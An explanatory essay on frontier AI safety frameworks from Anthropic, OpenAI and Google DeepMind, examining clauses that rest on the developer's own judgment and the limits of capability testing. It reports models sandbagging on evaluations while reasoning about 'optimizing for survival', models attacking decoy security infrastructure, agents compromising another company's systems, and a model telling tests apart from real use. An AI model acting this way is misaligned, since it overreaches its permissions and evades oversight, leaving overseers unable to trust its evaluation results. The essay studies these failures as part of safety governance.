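# Reliance on the Developer's Own Judgment in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks

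## What a safety framework is and who decides under it

A frontier AI safety framework is a document in which a company that builds the most capable ("frontier") AI models sets out how it will test them for severe dangers and what it will do if it finds any. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a harm counts as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Most frameworks focus on the same few risks, which are that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, automate cyberattacks, or do the work of expert AI researchers and so speed up AI development itself. Companies wrote the first frameworks voluntarily, but laws in California and the European Union now affect their contents.

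METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), whose version history starts on 19 September 2023 (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind in May 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework. That same month, at the AI Seoul Summit, sixteen companies agreed to publish such frameworks, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published one by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA.

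Most of these documents rest on a conditional promise that if a model reaches a capability threshold, meaning a described level of dangerous ability, the developer will respond in a specified way. The response is usually a set of safeguards, which are measures that reduce the risk, such as filters that block dangerous requests, monitoring of how people use the model, and protection of its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model, which a thief could copy and run). Under Amazon's framework, for example, the development team applies appropriate safeguards when evaluations demonstrate that a model has crossed a critical threshold. The response can also be to halt deployment or development. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and for halting development in eight.

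Until early 2026, Anthropic's policy committed it to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, dropped that commitment. The current text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), pairs each threshold with two lists of safeguards. The first contains those Anthropic plans to have in place regardless of its competitors, and the second contains those it recommends for the whole industry but does not promise to adopt alone. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Older versions of the policy also sorted safeguards into numbered tiers called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic still commits to keeping its protections against help with chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as the third tier,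 ASL-3.

### One model, from threat model to system card

OpenAI has documented GPT-6 Astra, which it released on 3 September 2026, in enough detail to follow a single model through the whole process. It judged Astra by the thresholds in version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, from April 2025. That version may soon be replaced. While Astra was still in testing, OpenAI promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to revise the framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) linked the rewrite to models approaching or reaching the framework's critical thresholds.

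The process starts long before any particular model exists, with a threat model, which describes how an ability could lead to severe harm and in whose hands. OpenAI tracks an ability closely only if its risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do with the tools of about 2021, and either immediate in its effects or impossible to remedy. Three areas meet all five criteria: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In cybersecurity, the worst case is a model that can find and exploit flaws in all kinds of software, which could let one actor break into military or industrial systems, or into OpenAI's own.

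OpenAI derives capability thresholds at two levels from each threat model. A model at the High level significantly increases the risk from existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before deploying it. A model at the Critical level opens a new route to severe harm with no ready precedent, and safeguards are also required during development, whether or not the company plans a release. In cybersecurity, a model reaches the Critical level if it can find and build working "zero-day" exploits (attacks on flaws the software's makers do not know about) of every severity, in many hardened real-world critical systems, without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

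OpenAI then evaluates every frontier model it plans to release, along with any other new or updated system that could plausibly reach a threshold not already covered by existing safeguards. If it is unclear whether a model falls under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a group of leaders from across OpenAI, decides. This is the first point at which the company's own judgment determines what happens next, because a model outside the framework's scope skips all the later steps.

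Some evaluations are automated tests with preset scores that indicate a model may have reached a threshold. The others, called "deep dives", are slower and more expensive, and can include attacks by human experts, laboratory studies or assessments by outside organisations. OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, with the best tools available, because a determined attacker would try to get the same performance from the model. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do.

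As evidence in this case, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model's training data might have included those flaws, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, that had become known more recently. Astra did far better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and also found and used two unreported flaws. In tests led by human experts, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the host computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to go from an ordinary user's permissions to full control.

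Staff compile the automated results in a Capabilities Report, and the SAG decides what they mean. OpenAI says the scores inform that decision, but that it is also a matter of "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". The group can conclude that the model has crossed the threshold, in which case it recommends the matching safeguards; conclude that it has not, in which case it can recommend no further action; or ask for a deep dive.

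On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September it announced that Astra did meet the threshold. It had already tightened its controls after the first, weaker finding, a step usually called precautionary activation.

OpenAI had already begun putting safeguards in place by then. Earlier in the summer, its agents had compromised the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a cybersecurity test. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. The framework calls for OpenAI to halt further development of a model at the Critical level in cybersecurity until the company has specified safeguards and security controls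 that would meet a Critical standard. After 7 August, OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet a stricter set of security controls and continued the rest. It held back its largest training run until 28 August. OpenAI set the stricter requirements and checked its own work against them, so here too it decided what could go ahead.

Before releasing Astra, OpenAI had to address the risks that people would misuse the model and that it would take unauthorised actions on its own. In tests that try to trick a model into giving forbidden cyber assistance, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. To test for unauthorised actions, OpenAI set up decoys to see whether a model facing very hard tasks would attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving them. GPT-5.6 Sol targeted the decoys in 56% of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI also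 added monitors that check Astra's reasoning and actions and can stop it partway through a task.

Under the framework, a Safeguards Report describes each route to harm, the measures against it, how well they work, and the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with those measures in place. The SAG reads this report alongside the Capabilities Report and also considers how much risk other developers' models already pose. It can find that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose stronger ones. For Astra, OpenAI announced on 1 September that it believed the safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk of severe harm. That belief allowed the release to go ahead, because a model at the High or Critical level may not be released without it.

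The decision to deploy is a separate step and can come with conditions. OpenAI released Astra broadly but at first limited its most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers. Defenders were to get wider access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

The last step is publication. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which appeared on release day, names Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level. The fuller account is in the system card, the report a developer publishes with a model to give its test results and determinations under the framework. OpenAI commits to including the scope of its testing, the results in each tracked area and its reasons for deploying, though it may redact or summarise this information. A developer can also change a system card after release. OpenAI (2026) amended Astra's on 22 September to add results on updated alignment tests,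 and again a week later to cover a new line of agents built on the model.

Anthropic also publishes system cards, and since February 2026 its policy has required a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all the models Anthropic offers to the public at a given date, plus internal models that it judges to pose significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed. For each threat, Anthropic must assess the risk that remains after its safeguards, discuss whether it believes it has crossed the relevant thresholds, and explain whether the benefits justify the risk. If it releases a model between reports that it determines to be significantly more capable than those it has publicly analysed, it must provide a separate analysis.

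### The people who make the determinations

At OpenAI, the SAG makes recommendations to leadership, meaning the CEO or someone the CEO designates, who decides matters such as whether to accept the residual risk and whether to release. Leadership also appoints the SAG's members, who serve one-year terms, and its chair, who makes the group's final decisions. OpenAI specifies that the SAG has no power to "filibuster", so leadership can act without its participation. The board of directors oversees both and can reverse a decision where necessary. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports.

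At Anthropic, the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether development or deployment plans that depend on it can proceed. Internal experts first assess the risks and draft the Risk Report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The two officers then receive the report and that feedback. The Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member responsible for carrying out the policy, also makes the judgment calls on how to interpret and apply it.

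After approving a Risk Report, the two officers share it and their decision with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that elects a majority of the board. Ordinarily the board and the trust only receive this information, but both must explicitly approve the report if marginal risk analysis plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. Anthropic uses this term for the argument that the risks from its own systems are relatively low given the risks that other developers' systems pose anyway.

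Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, sets out a five-step process: identify the risks, assess what the model could do without safeguards, apply safeguards, assess the residual risk, and determine whether that risk is acceptable. Its main thresholds are Critical Capability Levels, each of which describes the minimum capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm along some path. In April 2026 it added Tracked Capability Levels for risks that are significant but less extreme.

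A new frontier model normally gets a full assessment against these levels before its first release outside the company. For later versions, Google DeepMind decides whether the model has changed enough to need another. If it finds that a model reaches none of the levels, the framework treats the risk as acceptable without further steps. If a model reaches a level at which misuse becomes a concern, Google DeepMind assesses whether safeguards have made the remaining risk of an outside release acceptable. In doing so, it may consider how capable and how well protected other companies' public models are.

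An internal governance body makes the decisions under Google DeepMind's framework. According to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, this body must review and approve a safety case (a documented argument that the risk is acceptable) before broad deployment. The framework itself ties the safety case to models that have reached a Critical Capability Level. For a low-risk release, such as one to a small number of trusted testers, Google DeepMind may skip the full capability assessment if "the appropriate governance function" determines that the residual risk would be acceptable even if the model had reached one of these levels.

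## Clauses that depend on the company's judgment

Google DeepMind may skip a full capability assessment for a small release if its own governance function finds the residual risk acceptable. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra because it believed its safeguards were sufficient. Both decisions depend on the company's own conclusion. A commitment of this kind is a judgment-based clause, with the general form "if we determine that X, we will do Y". A fact-based clause has the form "if X, we will do Y" and applies whenever X is true, whatever the company believes.

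A company can only act on what it believes, so both kinds of clause lead it to the same action when it makes a decision. They differ if the belief later turns out to be wrong. A company that did not do Y has broken a fact-based clause if X was true, and a judgment-based clause if it had concluded that X was true.

### How a sincere mistake affects each promise

A developer about to release a model could make a fact-based promise, "we will not deploy if the risk is unacceptable", or a judgment-based one, "we will not deploy if we judge the risk unacceptable". Suppose there is a true answer about whether the risk is acceptable, for instance because everyone has agreed on the highest tolerable chance of a disaster. The table gives every combination.

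| Is the risk truly acceptable? | What does the company judge? | Does it deploy? | "...if the risk is unacceptable" | "...if we judge the risk unacceptable" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Acceptable | Yes | Kept | Kept |
| Yes | Unacceptable | Yes | Kept | Broken |
| No | Acceptable | Yes | Broken | Kept |
| No | Unacceptable | Yes | Broken | Broken |
| Either | Either | No | Kept | Kept |

If a company sincerely but mistakenly judges a model's risk acceptable and releases it, the company breaks the fact-based promise but keeps the judgment-based one, although the public faces the same danger under both. If a company releases a model it has judged too risky, and the risk turns out to be acceptable, it breaks only the judgment-based promise. The judgment-based promise therefore requires a company to follow its own findings but does not ensure that those findings are right.

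The table covers only cases where the company has reached a conclusion. A developer that ran no assessment, or found the evidence too mixed to reach a conclusion, has not judged the risk unacceptable, so the judgment-based promise above allows it to deploy. If the promise were "we will deploy only if we judge the risk acceptable", the same developer would have to wait. OpenAI uses this stricter form for models at its High and Critical levels.

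A company's staff may disagree, so frameworks name the officials whose judgment counts. At Anthropic, the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, so an engineer's private view that it has does not trigger anything.

### Vague terms, hedged verbs and exceptions

A clause can be vague without depending on the company's judgment. The first version of Anthropic's policy, from 2023, called for stronger safeguards on any model that would "substantially increase the risk" of deliberate catastrophe. "Substantially" is vague, but the condition is about what the model would do, so a biosecurity expert with access to the model could have argued that the model met the condition and that Anthropic had missed this.

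The threshold for automated AI research in the current policy, version 3.4, is much more precise, but the company still decides whether it has been met. Anthropic considers it met "if we determine" either that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or that AI progress has accelerated dramatically, probably because AI is automating the research. For the second condition, Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and at twice the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.

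Anthropic gives a worked example of doubling the rate of progress. If developers use three times as much computing power in a normal year and their algorithms become three times as efficient, the combined gain is ninefold. Doubling the rate would fit two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9, or 81 times. Few clauses in any framework are this exact, but this one is still qualified by the words "if we determine," so it depends on Anthropic's own judgment.

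Those words had practical consequences in 2026. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on extensive non-public data, found it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. On 10 November, Anthropic disclosed in a filing for its stock-market listing that it had "made a determination" that it met the threshold.

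Anthropic must obtain an external review of any heavily redacted Risk Report that covers a "highly capable" model, which it defines as one that it concludes has crossed this threshold. Even if the July models had already crossed the threshold, the duty would have started only when Anthropic concluded that they had. In this instance, METR published its review before Anthropic disclosed the determination, so the gap did not prevent outside review.

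A hedged verb weakens the promised action but does not change when the promise applies. Anthropic says it "will aim to minimize redactions" in its public Risk Reports. The promise covers every report, whatever Anthropic has concluded about its models, but Anthropic would break it only by failing to try. A clause that depends on the company's judgment can still use a firm verb. Anthropic says it "will publish" an analysis of the risks if it releases a model that it determines is significantly more capable than those it has publicly analysed.

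A power to make exceptions differs from a judgment-based clause because it releases a company from a duty that already applies. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions substantially in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. It said it would do this only in consultation with governments and would present the case publicly as far as possible, so people would probably have noticed. By contrast, a company that finds the risk acceptable under a judgment-based clause has no exception to announce.

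Companies can also rewrite the whole policy. At Anthropic, the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the company publishes a record of the changes. Holden Karnofsky, writing in a personal capacity, points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the company could always do this. Anthropic also warned in earlier versions of the policy that it might revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

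A single clause can mix several of these features. Anthropic counts a Risk Report as "significantly redacted" if it omits information that "a reasonable external safety researcher" would consider important, leaving readers of the public version unable to meaningfully assess its conclusions. "Important" is vague, but the test refers to someone outside the company. The policy then leaves the decision to "the judgment of the RSO, CEO, Board, or LTBT" (Long-Term Benefit Trust). Since any one of the four is enough, the trust could find a report significantly redacted even if the CEO disagreed.

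### Judgment without the words "we determine"

Many clauses seem to depend on facts, but only the company can check those facts. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* states that the company does not deploy a model whose residual risks "exceed acceptable risk levels" unless further measures sufficiently minimise the risk. The clause does not mention the company's judgment, but OpenAI decides what level is acceptable, tests a model that nobody outside the company may have seen, and holds the results. If no outsider could establish whether the condition is met before the company acts, the clause in practice depends on the company's judgment when it makes the decision.

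The clause's wording could still matter if leaked test results later showed that the risk had been far too high, because critics could cite it against OpenAI without proving what anyone there had believed. How far this is possible is part of the later argument about whether such commitments are falsifiable.

Anthropic's promises about its competitors also depend implicitly on its own judgment. If it has or will imminently have a highly capable model, and there is "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon develop one, Anthropic will require a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. It will delay development and deployment as needed until it has that argument. Anthropic judges whether the evidence is clear, and it acknowledges that it will often lack the necessary information and have to use its "best judgment". The delay can end once Anthropic no longer believes it has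 a significant lead, which makes the reliance on its judgment explicit.

A word such as "appropriate" can also make a clause depend on the company's judgment. Google DeepMind says on its *Frontier Safety* page that it involves outside parties "where required or appropriate". The company decides when their involvement is appropriate, although a law could settle when it is required.

Deadlines can depend on judgment too. Anthropic must publish a risk analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks, from misalignment or automated research, than any it has publicly analysed. Because the 30 days start with that determination, if the company takes two months to decide, the public may wait three months from the time the model became that risky.

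Some clauses limit this discretion. Anthropic decides which internal models are risky enough for a Risk Report to cover, but it says these will include at least any model it is deploying for large-scale, fully autonomous research. An employee who knew of such a deployment and saw that the next report omitted the model could point to a breach without arguing about how dangerous the model was.

An intermediate form of clause depends on the evidence the company has. For models covered by the EU's AI Act, OpenAI promises to update its report on a model if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that something has materially undermined its basis for accepting the risks. Of the wordings in these frameworks, this one comes closest to requiring competence as well as honesty. A developer would break this promise if it overlooked plain warning signs, even if it sincerely thought that all was well, but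 not if it took care and was still mistaken.

### Five things a clause can fix in advance

A framework can leave a finding to the company and still restrict how the company makes it. The clause can specify exactly what the company has to find, what evidence counts, what the company must do by default when that evidence is unclear, and who decides. It can also require a record, preferably public, that lets others reconstruct the decision. The table compares how four frameworks in force handle each of these.

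| | Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Risks are "justified by corresponding benefits" | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Residual risk is within "acceptable levels" | Residual risk is acceptable |
| Evidence | Capability and alignment tests, plus "other evidence we considered" | Test results and a "holistic judgment" | Test results and a "holistic judgment" | Capability assessment and an assessment of the safeguards |
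| Default if unclear | Automated-research threshold counts only "if we determine" that it is met | Advisory group can ask for deeper testing | OpenAI "treated models as crossing" a threshold in past cases it could not rule out | To skip the full assessment for a small release, assume the model has reached a critical level |
| Decider | CEO and RSO | CEO or the CEO's designate, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group | As in the Preparedness Framework; the Irish subsidiary's board has oversight for the EU | "The appropriate governance function" |
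| Record | Public Risk Report that discloses the existence of each redaction | System card with reasons for deployment | Documented justification, with details of the assessment in system cards | Safety case for models at a critical level |

The standards for acceptable risk leave the most to the company's judgment. OpenAI (2026) published the Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit new laws. The risks it covers include a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The death threshold is far below the thousands in the Preparedness Framework. These figures define how severe an event must be to count, but OpenAI doesn't say how probable such an event must be for the risk to become unacceptable. Two people could therefore agree on every number and still disagree about whether to deploy. Anthropic's standard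 also depends on a model's expected benefit, so someone who expects less benefit will tolerate less risk.

OpenAI considers preset scores when making a finding but does not treat them as decisive. A poor result can help rule out a capability, but a strong one does not establish that the model has it. OpenAI also weighs how sound the tests were. This may well be sensible, since a single test can mislead in either direction, but it means that nobody can work out from the published scores what OpenAI was bound to conclude.

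Although the entries on defaults look similar, OpenAI only describes something it did in the past, as an example of its caution, and does not promise to do it again. Google DeepMind's rule is stricter but covers only low-risk releases. In effect, the company assumes the worst about a capability it has not fully tested.

All four frameworks name a decision-maker, though Google DeepMind's names a function rather than a person. When Google DeepMind published an earlier version in September 2025, it said that its assessments now included "explicit determinations of risk acceptability" (Google DeepMind, 2025). This made the judgment a distinct step, but the company still made it. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April 2026 update, welcomed the new Tracked Capability Levels but called the governance section thin. It concluded that the framework still relied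 on internal judgment with little external accountability.

The records also vary in how much an outsider could do with them. The Frontier Governance Framework requires OpenAI's written justification to include the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification would stop being valid. Outsiders could watch for those conditions if OpenAI published them, but the framework only requires the company to document them.

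Fact-based clauses are more common in the procedural parts of a framework. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, share the unredacted text with at least 200 employees, and choose external reviewers with no financial interest in the company. People with the right access can check all of this by counting or looking. About once a year, Anthropic also commissions a third party to review whether it followed its main procedural commitments, but specifies that the review will not cover "substantive outcomes". Such a review could confirm that the CEO and the RSO followed the proper process when they approved a risk assessment, but not whether they were right to approve it.

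### From set safeguards to "a strong argument"

Anthropic's policy used to contain more fact-based clauses about the risks themselves. Version 1.0 defined early signs of autonomous self-replication as a 50% success rate on a listed set of tasks. Anthropic promised to test its models every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure of training that also counts improvements in method). It also promised to pause training if a model triggered a test before the next level's security measures were in place. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* similarly describes the original policy as setting fixed levels, requiring safeguards for each, and committing the company to pause if it could not implement them in time.

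This version also relied partly on Anthropic's judgment. Anthropic had to pause training first, but it could then determine that the test had been overly conservative and write a new one. Before resuming, it had to confirm that the model was not close to the next level of risk and update the published policy.

After a year, Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and listed several shortfalls. It finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. It replaced the specified autonomy tasks with others it considered better, although the policy could be read as requiring it to amend the text as well. Some tests also lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. Anthropic judged the risk from these shortfalls to be minimal and concluded that it needed more flexible rules and better tracking of compliance.

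Version 2.0, from October 2024, extended the testing interval to six months and replaced tests chosen in advance with a requirement for an affirmative case that a model was far enough below each threshold. Anthropic explained that preset tests might miss new dangers or trigger too early, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. The old autonomy threshold became a checkpoint that led to further evaluation and faster preparation of safeguards but did not automatically require those safeguards. The new version also began to define safeguards more by the result they had to achieve than by a list of measures.

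Although this gave the company more freedom over evidence, Anthropic kept a strict default. In version 2.2, from May 2025, it promised to treat a model as having crossed a threshold whenever it could not show that the model was far enough below it. Anthropic made this finding itself, but doubt counted against releasing the model under the weaker safeguards. Deployment under the stronger safeguards also depended on Anthropic's judgment, since it would deploy the model "if we determine that we have met" those safeguards and if it had also checked that the model did not need the level above.

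In Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, released in February 2026, Anthropic dropped fixed lists of controls for future levels of capability because it had found them "overly rigid". It instead describes what a developer should be able to argue. For models that could help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons, the developer should make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether by using the developer's products or by stealing the model weights. Anthropic lists measures that this "will likely require", such as safeguards that are hard to get around reliably, but the requirement is to make the argument successfully.

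In its announcement of the new version, Anthropic said that its preset capability levels had turned out to be much more ambiguous than it expected. In biology, its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those passes did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that it supported also gave ambiguous results. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

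This is a good reason to leave the evidence open, but it does not explain why Anthropic dropped the default of applying stronger safeguards when in doubt. Version 2.2 had that default and also left the evidence open, and Anthropic says that it took this precautionary approach in practice. Version 3.4 has no general rule of that kind. The loss matters less for known chemical and biological weapons, since Anthropic promises to keep its ASL-3 protections in place anyway. It matters more for automated research, where the threshold counts as met only once the company determines that it is.

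The better explanation is that the old rule could have forced the company to stop at higher levels. Anthropic cites a report by the research institute RAND, which found that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from the national security community. If a company must act as though a model has crossed a threshold whenever it is unsure, and no company can build the safeguards for that threshold alone, then uncertainty is enough to stop it. Anthropic could have kept the rule by defining the higher safeguards so that they were easy to meet, but it thought this would betray the purpose of the policy. Karnofsky expected the move away from "hard commitments" to upset some people.

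Anthropic now recommends the strong argument to the whole industry but commits itself to requiring one only in limited circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead. It concedes that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment. It would prefer that third parties decide which developers must make these arguments and which arguments are adequate. Until then, Anthropic's own officers decide whether its arguments are good enough.

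## Ruling out a capability

A company decides whether a model needs safeguards before it asks whether those safeguards are good enough. If it concludes from evidence that the model lacks a dangerous capability, it rules that capability out and can release the model under lighter protections. The evidence has to support the claim that nobody who gets hold of the model, however skilled or patient, could use it to carry out the dangerous task.

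### Why a failed test shows less than a passed one

A model that passes a well-made test can do the task in it, but one that fails may lack the ability or may have had poor instructions, the wrong tools, a faulty grader or bad luck. A pass can also mislead if the model has memorised the answers or broken the rules, but a tester can check a pass by reading through what the model did. There is no equivalent check for an ability that did not appear.

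Companies cannot test most dangerous capabilities directly, because they cannot let a model carry out a real attack. Instead, they use easier tasks that any model with the capability should be able to do. A model that really cannot do these tasks lacks the capability, but one that can do them may lack it too, because a real attack is harder. So only a low score can rule out a capability, but careless testing also tends to produce low scores. Once models score highly, the evaluation is saturated and can no longer show that the capability is absent.

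Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) shows how much a score can depend on the tester. One task was to speed up a kernel, a piece of low-level code that does heavy calculations. Anthropic estimated that a human expert would need about 8 hours to make the code 200 times faster and about 40 hours to make it 300 times faster. With Anthropic's standard scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and organises its work), Opus 4.6 made the code at most 190 times faster. With an experimental scaffold, it made the code 427 times faster. Someone who had tried only the standard scaffold would have thought the model fell just short of what an expert could do in 8 hours, although it could do better than an expert with 40 hours.

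Elicitation means drawing out a model's full ability, and testers cannot know how much a better method would add until somebody finds one. Some weaknesses in testing are easier to correct. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.2 Thinking, refused or gave deliberately limited answers to 30% of the questions on one biology test, which made it look less knowledgeable than it was. OpenAI counts such answers as correct when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic tested several versions of Opus 4.6 from different points in training, including some without safety training, and used the best score any version achieved.

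A tester can also make too few attempts. Suppose a model tries a task 30 times, independently, and fails every time. If its true chance of success on each try is p, the chance of 30 failures in a row is (1 − p)^30. The usual 95% confidence limit is the value of p at which so long a run of failures would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^30 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

A model that fails every trial in the test could therefore still have a true success rate as high as about 10%. An attacker who made ten attempts with such a model, and could tell which had worked, would succeed at least once about 63% of the time. The tester would need 299 failures in a row to bring the upper limit on the success rate below 1%.

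Thirty is a realistic number, since Anthropic reports running 30 trials of each evaluation when it tested whether Opus 4.6 could do AI research. The calculation also assumes that the failures are independent. Thirty attempts with the same scaffold share its weaknesses, so the real uncertainty is larger than the calculated value, and no number of repeats would have revealed the 427-fold speedup.

Running more trials does not help rule out a capability if the model fails on purpose, which is known as sandbagging. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes sandbagged on questions about subjects such as biology and chemistry, even when nobody had given it an explicit goal. In some cases the model reasoned about "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its deployment. OpenAI already treated the model as High capability in biology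 and chemistry, so low scores there could not have led to lighter safeguards. But such scores could mislead a company that relied on them to rule out a capability.

A model has more scope to do this if it can tell when someone is testing it. The Opus 4.6 system card, as quoted in the commentary *Claude Opus 4.6*, reports that the model could often distinguish evaluations from real use, even when it did not say so. Anthropic had also used Opus 4.6 to debug the software for its own evaluations under time pressure. The company acknowledged that a model with harmful goals could use such a role to influence the results. It found no evidence that Opus 4.6 had such goals and did not think the risk was significant in this case.

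### What the company does when the evidence is unclear

Testers often can't clearly demonstrate a capability or make a convincing case that it is absent. The company's next step then depends on its default rule, which may be to apply safeguards unless it has ruled the capability out, or to apply them only if someone has shown that the capability exists.

| What the evidence supports | "Safeguards unless ruled out" | "Safeguards only if shown" |
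|---|---|---|
| The model has the capability | Apply safeguards | Apply safeguards |
| Unclear | Apply safeguards | Do not apply them |
| The model lacks the capability | Do not apply them | Do not apply them |

The two rules lead to different decisions only in unclear cases, but these become more common as models improve. Models saturate the easier tests well before anyone can show that they have the capability. A company that follows the first rule then puts its stronger safeguards on every new frontier model, while one that follows the second waits for a demonstration, which might come from an attacker. But under the first rule, misuse filters block some legitimate work, and a company may spend months defending against something its model cannot do.

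Anthropic's policy contained the first rule until February 2026, and the company applied it to chemical and biological weapons when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes this as the company's first deployment under the stronger ASL-3 protections, which its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had not needed. The report explains that the policy allowed Anthropic to deploy a model under a higher standard than it was sure the model needed. In this precautionary activation, Anthropic applied the safeguards without finding that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold.

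The test results show why Anthropic hesitated. Its *Risk Report* (2026) describes a trial in which participants had two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Some could use only the internet, while others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The internet-only group averaged 25%, and the group with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%, or 2.53 times as much. Anthropic had set its threshold at 2.8 times, so the model was below it.

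However, Claude Opus 4's score of 63% had a margin of error of 13 points either way, so its range included the 70% that would have met the threshold of 2.8 times. Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model from the same release, scored 42%, give or take 11 points, and even the top of its range was far below 70%. Other evidence on Opus 4 was also mixed. Every participant who used it made critical errors, but biosecurity specialists who questioned it over three days thought it substantially increased the risk in parts of the process. Anthropic ruled out the need for ASL-3 protections for Sonnet 4 but not for Opus 4.

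Nine months later, Anthropic still had "significant uncertainty" about how much risk Opus 4 and its successors posed. By then it was running these expensive trials only on models below the frontier, to find out whether weaker safeguards would be enough. This makes sense under the default rule, because a trial cannot change the treatment of a model that will get the stronger safeguards anyway. But the rule also gives Anthropic less reason to find out whether its precaution was necessary.

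OpenAI made a similar decision about cybersecurity on 5 February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. A model reaches the High threshold for cybersecurity if it removes the bottlenecks that stop attackers from scaling up their operations. It could do so by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and use of flaws that matter in real operations. OpenAI studied past incidents that caused severe harm in these ways and found that each required three skills: finding advanced exploits, carrying out an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to scale up or avoid detection.

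OpenAI chose a test for each skill. One was a set of professional-level hacking puzzles, another used real flaws in web applications, and the third, Cyber Range, involved attacks on simulated networks. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass the preset score on all three. It completed 12 of the 15 Cyber Range scenarios, compared with 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex, and in one of them it worked out unaided how to take over a server by reverse-engineering its software.

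OpenAI still regarded success on all three tests as "necessary but not sufficient" for the High threshold. The simulated networks were tidier than real ones and had no defenders watching for intruders. The security company Irregular also found that the model solved none of the challenges in its test of long, multi-stage attacks. If safeguards were required only once a capability had been shown, OpenAI could have used this evidence to justify a release without extra protections. Instead it treated the model as High because it could not rule out that the model had reached that threshold. It added monitoring and identity checks for people who often used the most sensitive functions, although critics later disputed whether it had done everything its framework required.

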